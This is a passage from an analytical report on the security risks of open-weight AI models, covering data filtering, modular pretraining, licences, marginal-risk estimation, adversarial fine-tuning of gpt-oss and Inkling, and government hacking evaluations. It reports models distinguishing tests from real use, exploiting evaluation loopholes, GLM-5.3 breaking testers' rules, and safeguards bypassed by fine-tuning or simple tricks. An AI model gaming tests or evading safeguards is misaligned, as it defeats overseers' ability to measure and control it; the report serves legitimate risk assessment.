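Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but did not leave it unable to hack. The version that kept the data scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and removing it erased only about a sixth of that gain. Constantin reports that Moonshot aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By the company's own figures it succeeded, since a rival open-weight model scored higher.

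The most likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes much the same understanding as finding and fixing one. A language model can write good essays without knowing anything about viruses, but it can hardly become an excellent programmer without learning how programs fail. Moonshot wanted its model to excel at programming, and the released version scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

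But this was a milder treatment than the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, because Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which had already learned from its original training data before Moonshot removed anything. Filtering security material from the beginning might have a larger effect on a model, but it might also weaken its programming ability more. The comparison doesn't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points. For now, a rule requiring developers to filter out hacking data late in training would probably reduce skill modestly.

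### Removable modules

If a developer filters virology out of the training data, vaccine researchers lose it along with everyone else, unless the developer pays to train a second model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get versions with and without the subject from one training run. The method, GRAM, adds small extra modules to the layers of a model, one for each sensitive subject. When a batch of training text is about virology, training always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the shared part of the model, so most of what the model learns about virology should end up in the module. The developer can later delete the module to remove much of the model's virology knowledge.

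A developer could then offer the complete model to vetted users through an API and publish a version without the sensitive modules. Unlike Fable and Mythos, the two versions would differ in the model itself.

Roland and colleagues tested the method on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The model, trained once with GRAM, roughly matched five separately filtered models, which together took five times as much computing. Fine-tuning reversed most of the effect of "unlearning", in which the developer tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. It restored less of the knowledge when the developer had deleted a module instead.

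GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they normally are for internet data. In one experiment, the researchers labelled only half of the training text. They then compared each stripped model with an ordinary model at different stages of its training, to find when the two predicted text on the sensitive subjects equally well. The match came 85% of the way through training for filtering and 60% for GRAM, which means that less knowledge remained with GRAM. The 60% figure is high partly because much of a small model's skill at predicting virology papers is general skill with language, which no filter would remove. The researchers suspect that once labelled examples have made the virology module specialised, the model tends to store what it learns from unlabelled virology text there too.

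The method's main limitation is scale. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and both GRAM and filtering removed subjects more thoroughly as the models grew. This partly answers the complaint that nobody had studied scaling, but Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than the largest model they tried. Their simulated attacker also had only about half a million tokens, compared with the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover part of what they removed.

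They also didn't test what happens when a developer further trains the model to follow instructions or complete tasks. Moonshot traced part of its model's hacking ability to that later training, so a module deleted from an early version might not contain abilities the model gains later. A model with the module deleted could presumably still use a virology paper that a user gives it, just as the filtered models could.

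### Licence terms

Developers can also write restrictions into a contract. Many publish an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden purposes such as weapons work or fraud. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found a licence for 85% of the models but a reference to a use policy for only 21.2%.

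Many developers choose a standard open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences conflict with use policies because they give everyone broad rights to use, change and pass on the work. They follow a definition of open source that forbids discrimination between fields of use, so a developer can't use one and also ban military applications. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' documentation doesn't mention it and their licences are permissive.

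Even a clearly written policy may not bind anyone. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and never agreed to. Whether copyright covers model weights is also unsettled, since copyright requires a human author. A developer who can't see how people use a model will rarely discover a violation.

Licence restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the cases where developers used a model in an application, they replaced its restrictive terms with a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences also tend to loosen when people publish altered models. Some of these changes may breach the original licence.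 Google's licence for Gemma, for example, requires anyone who passes on the model or an altered version to include the agreement and its limits on use.

These losses probably come more from carelessness than from crime. Use restrictions may be getting more common in the original licences. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with use policies had been replacing unrestricted ones as a share of downloads. A company with a legal department and a reputation to protect may well obey such a policy if it reaches them. A ransomware gang will ignore it, since it is already breaking more serious laws.

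### Tracing where a model came from

If a harmful model turns up on a website, it would help to know which published model its maker started from, but the documentation often omits this. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) could study only models whose training data is declared in a standard form, which are 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. Chae and colleagues add that developers rarely disclose when they have trained a model on another model's outputs. A model's origin is also harder to trace when it has been altered repeatedly, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 7% of downloads to models that have been through at least two rounds of alteration.

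Researchers are looking in the models themselves for evidence of where they came from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so comparing two models' weights can reveal that they are related. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses how to tell which of two related open-weight models came from the other. Casper and colleagues count this kind of tracing among the few safeguards that apply after release, because it could show researchers how models spread and what people do with them.

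Tracing could help a hosting site find altered copies of a model it has decided to remove, or help a court decide whose model contributed to a harm. However, tracing requires a model to examine. Police may find one on a suspect's seized computer, but when someone runs a model at home and sends out only phishing emails, investigators have just the emails to examine.

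## How is the added risk of an open release measured?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair a mistake afterwards, so it has to estimate the harm before release. Researchers usually estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. For example, a model adds almost no risk by describing how a virus spreads if an encyclopedia has the same description, but it might add a great deal by telling a beginner why an experiment keeps failing.

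*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the standard method for assessing the added risk of an open release. Within a year, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in favour of judging the risks of openness this way. People who agree on the concept can still reach very different results, mostly because they compare the release with different baselines.

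### Six steps, two examples

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed their method from computer security, where analysts first set out who might attack and how. Anyone who assesses a form of misuse should go through six steps. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
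| 2. Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools that search for flaws | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first and pay outsiders who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Added risk | No evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models | Users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, with several documented victims |
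| 5. Ease of defence | Models also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems | Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so only the specially tailored versions and the images are realistic targets |
| 6. Uncertainty | Assumes that defenders keep getting the best tools and invest in them | Old models will remain in use even if new ones are safer |

They judged the added risk low in the first case and considerable in the second. An image generator that runs on a phone is far less capable than frontier models, but it gave people without technical skill a new ability, and their victims had few defences. A law that covered only the most capable models would not apply to it.

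The first judgement dates from early 2024, and Moonshot's tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro show that open models have since become much better at hacking. The judgement is still a useful example of the method.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. Each study covered a different kind of misuse, ranging from phishing to biological weapons. Six of the studies were incomplete. One, for example, found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but it did not establish how much of that information was already on the internet. Incomplete studies aren't necessarily wrong, as Kapoor and colleagues stress, but these six could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk. Researchers were also covering different steps under different assumptions, which helps explain why the debate had been so heated.

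The method leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and the drawbacks of withholding it, and it can't account for kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release the model.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The six steps don't produce a number, but a simple formula shows what a number would depend on:

added harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D × T

N is the number of attempts per year, p₀ is the share that succeed with existing models and tools (the baseline), and p₁ is the share that succeed once the new model is available. D is the harm per successful attempt, and T is the number of years until an equivalent tool would have existed anyway.

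Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack on hospitals 200 times a year and succeed 2.0% of the time, or four times a year. A new open-weight model raises the success rate to 2.5%, or five attacks a year. An equally useful model would have appeared half a year later anyway, so the release causes 200 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.5 extra successful attacks. If each one does $10 million of damage, the added harm is $5 million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for the most serious kinds of attack.

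The formula assumes a constant number of attempts, but a model that makes an attack easier will probably tempt more people to try. If attempts rose from 200 to 300 a year, there would be 7.5 successes a year instead of four. Over the half-year, there would be 1.75 extra attacks instead of 0.5, and more of them would come from the added attempts than from the higher success rate.

T depends on the capability lag between served and open-weight models, and on what counts as equivalent. If a served model with the same skills appears half a year later but its provider blocks most of a criminal's requests, it isn't an equivalent tool for the criminal. T then runs until another developer publishes comparable weights, which could take much longer.

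### Compared with what?

The success rate at the baseline depends on what attackers could use if the developer kept the weights private. Here is the same invented release against three baselines, with attempts and the half-year unchanged:

| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Success rate with the new model | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.0 |
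| Served models with safeguards | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| Other open-weight models as well | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 |

The added risk in the first row is four times that in the last, although the model and the criminals are the same. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

For a developer deciding about one model, the last row seems right, since attackers will use the best tool they can get and the developer can't withdraw other companies' models. Someone who wants to know how AI as a whole has affected security needs the first row. A rule that applies to every developer changes which open-weight models exist, so a legislator judging such a rule should compare a world with open releases to one with only served models, at least for future releases that the rule could prevent.

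The middle row also requires an estimate of how well served models' safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a served model is safe, since users can get around its safeguards too. If they often do, the middle row moves closer to the third. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that results are hard to compare without a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

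### When small steps add up

Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide the cumulative increase in risk. Suppose five developers each publish a model, six months apart, and each model raises the success rate of attacks by half a percentage point over the one before. The rate goes from 2.0% to 4.5%, and successful attacks rise from four a year to nine.

Each developer could truthfully report that its release would cause only 0.5 extra attacks, since the next model would arrive in half a year anyway. The five reports add up to 2.5 attacks, but if none of the five had published, there would have been 7.5 fewer attacks over those two and a half years, and five fewer in every year after that. The reports leave out most of the harm because each developer treats earlier releases as part of the baseline and later ones as inevitable.

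In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI assessed one of the company's own releases. They warned that a series of open releases could push model abilities to dangerous levels without any single clear jump, so developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

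An absolute limit would block the fifth release in the example even though it adds no more risk than the first. But it could also block a developer whose model adds no risk because a competitor beyond the regulator's reach has already published a more capable model. Marginal risk is a suitable measure for decisions about one model, but a regulator also needs to track the total risk, which no single developer controls.

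### Attacking a test copy

The success rate used so far is invented. To learn how much risk a real model would add, a developer has to test it, and testing only the version it plans to publish isn't enough. Wallace and colleagues criticised earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, because their developers had estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so the refusal rate is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

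The alternative is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a test copy to comply with harmful requests, and sometimes to become better at harmful tasks, then compares it with the baseline. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for estimating the real-world risks of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary questioning gives only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behavior, and that the gap between a model with its safeguards and one without them grows with the model's size. They also list other alterations that a thorough test should cover, such as editing the model's weights directly or merging it with another model.

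### What OpenAI did to gpt-oss

OpenAI tested the larger of its two gpt-oss models this way before releasing it in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, specialist data and several million dollars of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the role of this attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

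The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. The biology version learned to search the web and practised on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

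OpenAI's threshold for concern in biology was the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that o3, one of its served models, fell below that threshold, which made o3 a useful baseline. The comparison below sets the fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 and open-weight models from other companies. The experts' scores come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

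| Biology test | Experts' score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about making a biological threat | 20% | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | Worse | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
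| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Worse | Worse | Clearly better |

In the first row, the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, so that score did not measure how well it could answer. After the simulated attack trained away the refusals, it scored higher than the experts.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

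The hacking version scored slightly higher than the original gpt-oss on professional-level challenges, but the difference could have been chance, and o3 still did better. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, no model succeeded without help. Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

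OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison may understate the added risk of gpt-oss in one way and overstate it in another. In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a served model by tricking it or splitting up a request. Ordinary attackers faced o3's safeguards and probably got less, so a score below this version's doesn't prove that gpt-oss would give attackers less than o3 already did. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm or give most of them web access. Those models could probably have scored higher, which would make the added risk of gpt-oss smaller than the comparison suggests.

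The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added two other Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, after they came out. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, these two models were good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen because other companies had published their models first.

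OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check the work: the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. In response, it added the test with unpublished protocols. OpenAI still chose the attacker, the baseline and most of the tests, and it had a commercial interest in the result.

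### The assessment of Inkling

A year later, the American company Thinking Machines assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in a similar way. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published in July 2026, describes the main question as whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available, which by then included gpt-oss.

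The company's internal tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and more general misuse. The tests also paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, pictures and sound. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme or sabotage its task. The four organisations found no abilities that would meaningfully raise the risk above that of existing open-weight models, and no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have.

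Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. The altered models remained comparable to existing open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This attack was milder than OpenAI's because it removed the refusals but, as the company describes it, didn't train the models to become better at biology or hacking. The account doesn't include scores, the names of the comparison models or the amount of computing used in the attack, so readers have to trust the company's judgement more than with gpt-oss. But Thinking Machines' assessment, unlike OpenAI's scores, covered whether a model might make existing abilities easier to use, for example because it can handle pictures and sound or is easy to customise. In the formula, greater ease of use could raise the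 number of attempts even if the model is no more skilled than its rivals.

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open-weight models, so it could conclude that Inkling added little risk even if open-weight models as a group had become much more dangerous since 2025. The company accepts that the balance will change as its models approach the frontier, and it favours widening access in stages.

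### Tests suited to open weights

Most developers seem to do much less than this. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four evaluation approaches for such models and found that only one family met all four and most met none. They argue that current practice developed around closed models and doesn't account for the distinct risks of open ones.

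Tse and colleagues make a strong case for separate tests. The provider of a served model can reasonably test the whole system, including its filters, because that is what users will face. With an open-weight model, the user decides which parts of the system to keep. Tse and colleagues add that outside auditors need full access to the weights, since an attacker will have it, and that a developer should test again after any material change to the model's training, tools or form of release. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a served one, because it has more potential attackers and fewer safeguards.

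But a legal duty to run tests should take their cost into account. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that regulators need to know how much an evaluation reveals and how burdensome it is, so that they can choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. A simulated attack that costs a few million dollars is a small expense for a company that spent hundreds of millions on its model, but for a university laboratory it could exceed the cost of the whole project.

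Tse and colleagues would therefore decide how much scrutiny a release needs by comparing the model with the best served models. A more capable model would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model at the same level would go through standard tests, and one well below it would need only a simplified evaluation. This is sensible for hacking and weapons, where the most capable models are the main worry. It works less well for sexual images, where weak models already cause harm, and the harm from a series of lightly tested releases could still accumulate.

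### What a test before release can miss

A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but proving that none exists is much harder. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, made this point to Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 and added that more investment was unlikely to solve the problem soon. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that its served model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Unlike a developer who publishes weights, Anthropic could still restrict access later.

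Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Attackers' methods will also improve after the release. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small training sets with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone with better data or software could make the same weights more capable years later.

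The result also depends on the attacker the testers have in mind, which Zhang finds developers often leave vague. Zhang proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. Medical researchers similarly fix the details of a trial in advance so that they can't change the question after seeing the results. OpenAI was fairly specific about money and skill but said less about how long its imagined attacker would keep trying. This matters because someone with a year could easily make 367 tries.

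Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't give the success rate in the formula. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker might find difficult, and someone who can answer questions about a protocol may still fail in the laboratory. Trials in which people attempt such tasks with and without a model come closer to measuring the success rate. Neither OpenAI nor Thinking Machines published an estimate of how many people would try, how much harm each success would do, or how soon another developer would have released an equivalent model.

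## What does the evidence show for cyberattacks and biological weapons?

In hacking tests, open-weight models now perform as well as the best served models did four to seven months earlier, and the newest can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network without human help. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. In the largest laboratory trial, beginners with AI models completed the core tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet. But the models dated from mid-2025, and so few people succeeded that the researchers could have missed a moderate benefit. Criminal use of open-weight models is even harder to measure, because nobody keeps records of what people do with their own copies.

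### How far open-weight models trail in hacking

The capability lag is the time between a served model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Testers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tasks, finding the served model that did about as well as the new open-weight one, and counting the months between their releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model first had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about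 as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking.

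AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gave the network attack less weight because it had only a few such simulations. A stall is also hard to interpret because the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task.

The open-weight models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

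| What AISI compared | Served model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run of the network attack | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help when the weaker model has some chance of success on each attempt, but they don't help with a step it can't do at all.

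AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup to maximize their performance. But the simulated network has no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, just before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack, with partial credit for intermediate stages such as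 crashing the browser. The final stage is taking control by running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the final stage. The strongest served models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

In the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two strongest served models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They called the results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run. They also switched off the served models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what a criminal would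 get from each.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many hacking tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in October 2026, level with the best served models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best served models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

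Epoch's lag looks longer than AISI's partly because Epoch counted back from October rather than from August, when GLM-5.3 came out. The same scores give a lag of about four or five months when measured from one release to the next, as AISI does.

The newest result supports the same conclusion. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported tests on new and better protected simulated networks. Mythos 5 came out in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference could easily be luck. On a harder version of the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never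 did. Each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any task, and Moonshot's filtering evidently left it with plenty of skill.

The danger can grow even if open-weight models stay the same distance behind served ones. In July, AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that served models made in the spring. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had largely done so, but the best served models had also improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, again with their safeguards off. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could do it. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects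 open-weight models to match today's best served models in 2027.

Some of the scores may also overstate the models' abilities. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 carried out multistage attacks but also broke the testers' instructions. A model that finds the answer by breaking a test's rules may still be dangerous, but its score doesn't measure the skill the test was built for.

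### What defenders can do with a few months

A lag helps defenders if they can use the stronger served model to find flaws and get them fixed before criminals have an equivalent. Anthropic tried to arrange this in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, the same Anthropic researchers judged that GLM-5.3 had abilities similar to Mythos Preview's. In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, GLM-5.3's developer, but the gap it reports fits the estimates from AISI and Epoch.

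Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was one of the organisations with early access. Its engineers credit their progress partly to more capable models and partly to their own better methods for directing the models and filtering out false reports (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). A defender without such methods would presumably benefit less from the same access.

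Mythos Preview's advantage over other served models shrank even faster. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten runs, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI could screen GPT-5.5's users, so defenders probably lost less of their head start than they would have if OpenAI had published the weights.

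Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find 2,000 serious flaws a month but programmers can repair only 800. After five months they know of 10,000 flaws and have repaired 4,000. If an open-weight model with the same skill is released then, attackers can still find the other 6,000. The head start helped, especially if programmers repaired the worst flaws first, but searching faster would have added little because programmers were already finding out about more flaws than they could repair. Such an imbalance may well exist, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities after Mythos as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale.

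A fix can even help attackers temporarily. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a repair to its code and see where the flaw was before most users receive the update. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap. Exploiting it used to require scarce expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could now do the work.

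The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, in one case within 12 hours. It built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The repaired flaws alone couldn't get past the protections in the most recent versions, so the model combined them with an unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

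Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and earlier tests. A real attacker would also have to pay for some of this work, at least until somebody shared a working setup. The researchers spent roughly another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't think this proves Chrome is safe from a stronger open-weight model or better instructions.

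Closed-source software has the same problem in a milder form, because an attacker can compare the program before and after an update. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 fixes to the core of Windows without the source code, and the model produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Ament and colleagues had not tried this with open-weight models but expect the threat to grow.

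All this makes the last step, getting updates onto people's machines, more urgent. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but a week is still longer than the two days GLM-5.3 had. Developers can also keep a fix secret until the update is ready. A hospital whose scanners need the manufacturer's approval for every change may be exposed for much longer than someone whose browser updates itself.

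Z.AI tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That is long enough to learn what a model can do, but software makers around the world could hardly fix the vulnerabilities it finds in that time.

### Whether open models help defenders as much as attackers

Many security researchers would object that this ignores the defensive uses of open-weight models. A company can run the same model on its own code. It knows its systems and can test them openly, while an intruder has to guess how they work and avoid detection. Repairing a flaw also stops every attacker from using it. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that defenders can benefit from its abilities.

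Hugging Face's experience in July supports the argument. When served models refused to analyse the attack, the company had to use an open-weight model instead. The Decoder, a news site, noted that fending off the attackers still took real effort.

However, Mozilla got its help from a served model, so its experience doesn't show how much defenders gain from published weights. If vetted defenders can already use a stronger served model, publishing a weaker one mainly helps defenders whom the provider turned away or who can't send their data to another company. A criminal whom the served model's safeguards would stop could gain the published model's full abilities. The argument that both sides gain equally is therefore most convincing where vetting works badly. If providers approved defenders quickly and stopped blocking their work, the case for open weights in security would be weaker, though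 privacy and independence from a vendor would remain good reasons for them.

How much a model helps defenders also depends on their resources. A browser maker with hundreds of engineers can search its code for flaws every night and ship a repair within days. A small clinic mostly waits for other companies to update their products, and it has no one to run the search even if the model is free. At $42 per success, the figure for a poorly defended simulated network, an attacker could afford to target many clinics.

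No test so far settles the overall balance between attackers and defenders. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, with or without AI, and Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the balance. My reading, which the evidence doesn't rule out, is that attackers probably gain most in the weeks after a more capable open-weight model appears, because they can build an attack in days while updates take longer to spread. Over several years, the same models may leave software with fewer flaws to exploit.

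Governments seem to be preparing for both attackers and defenders to have these tools. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to act against faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as an admission that nobody can confine AI's hacking ability to well-meaning users any longer. I think his title goes too far. Project Glasswing's early repairs happened because Anthropic had restricted access, even if the advantage lasted only months.

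### What beginners achieved in the laboratory

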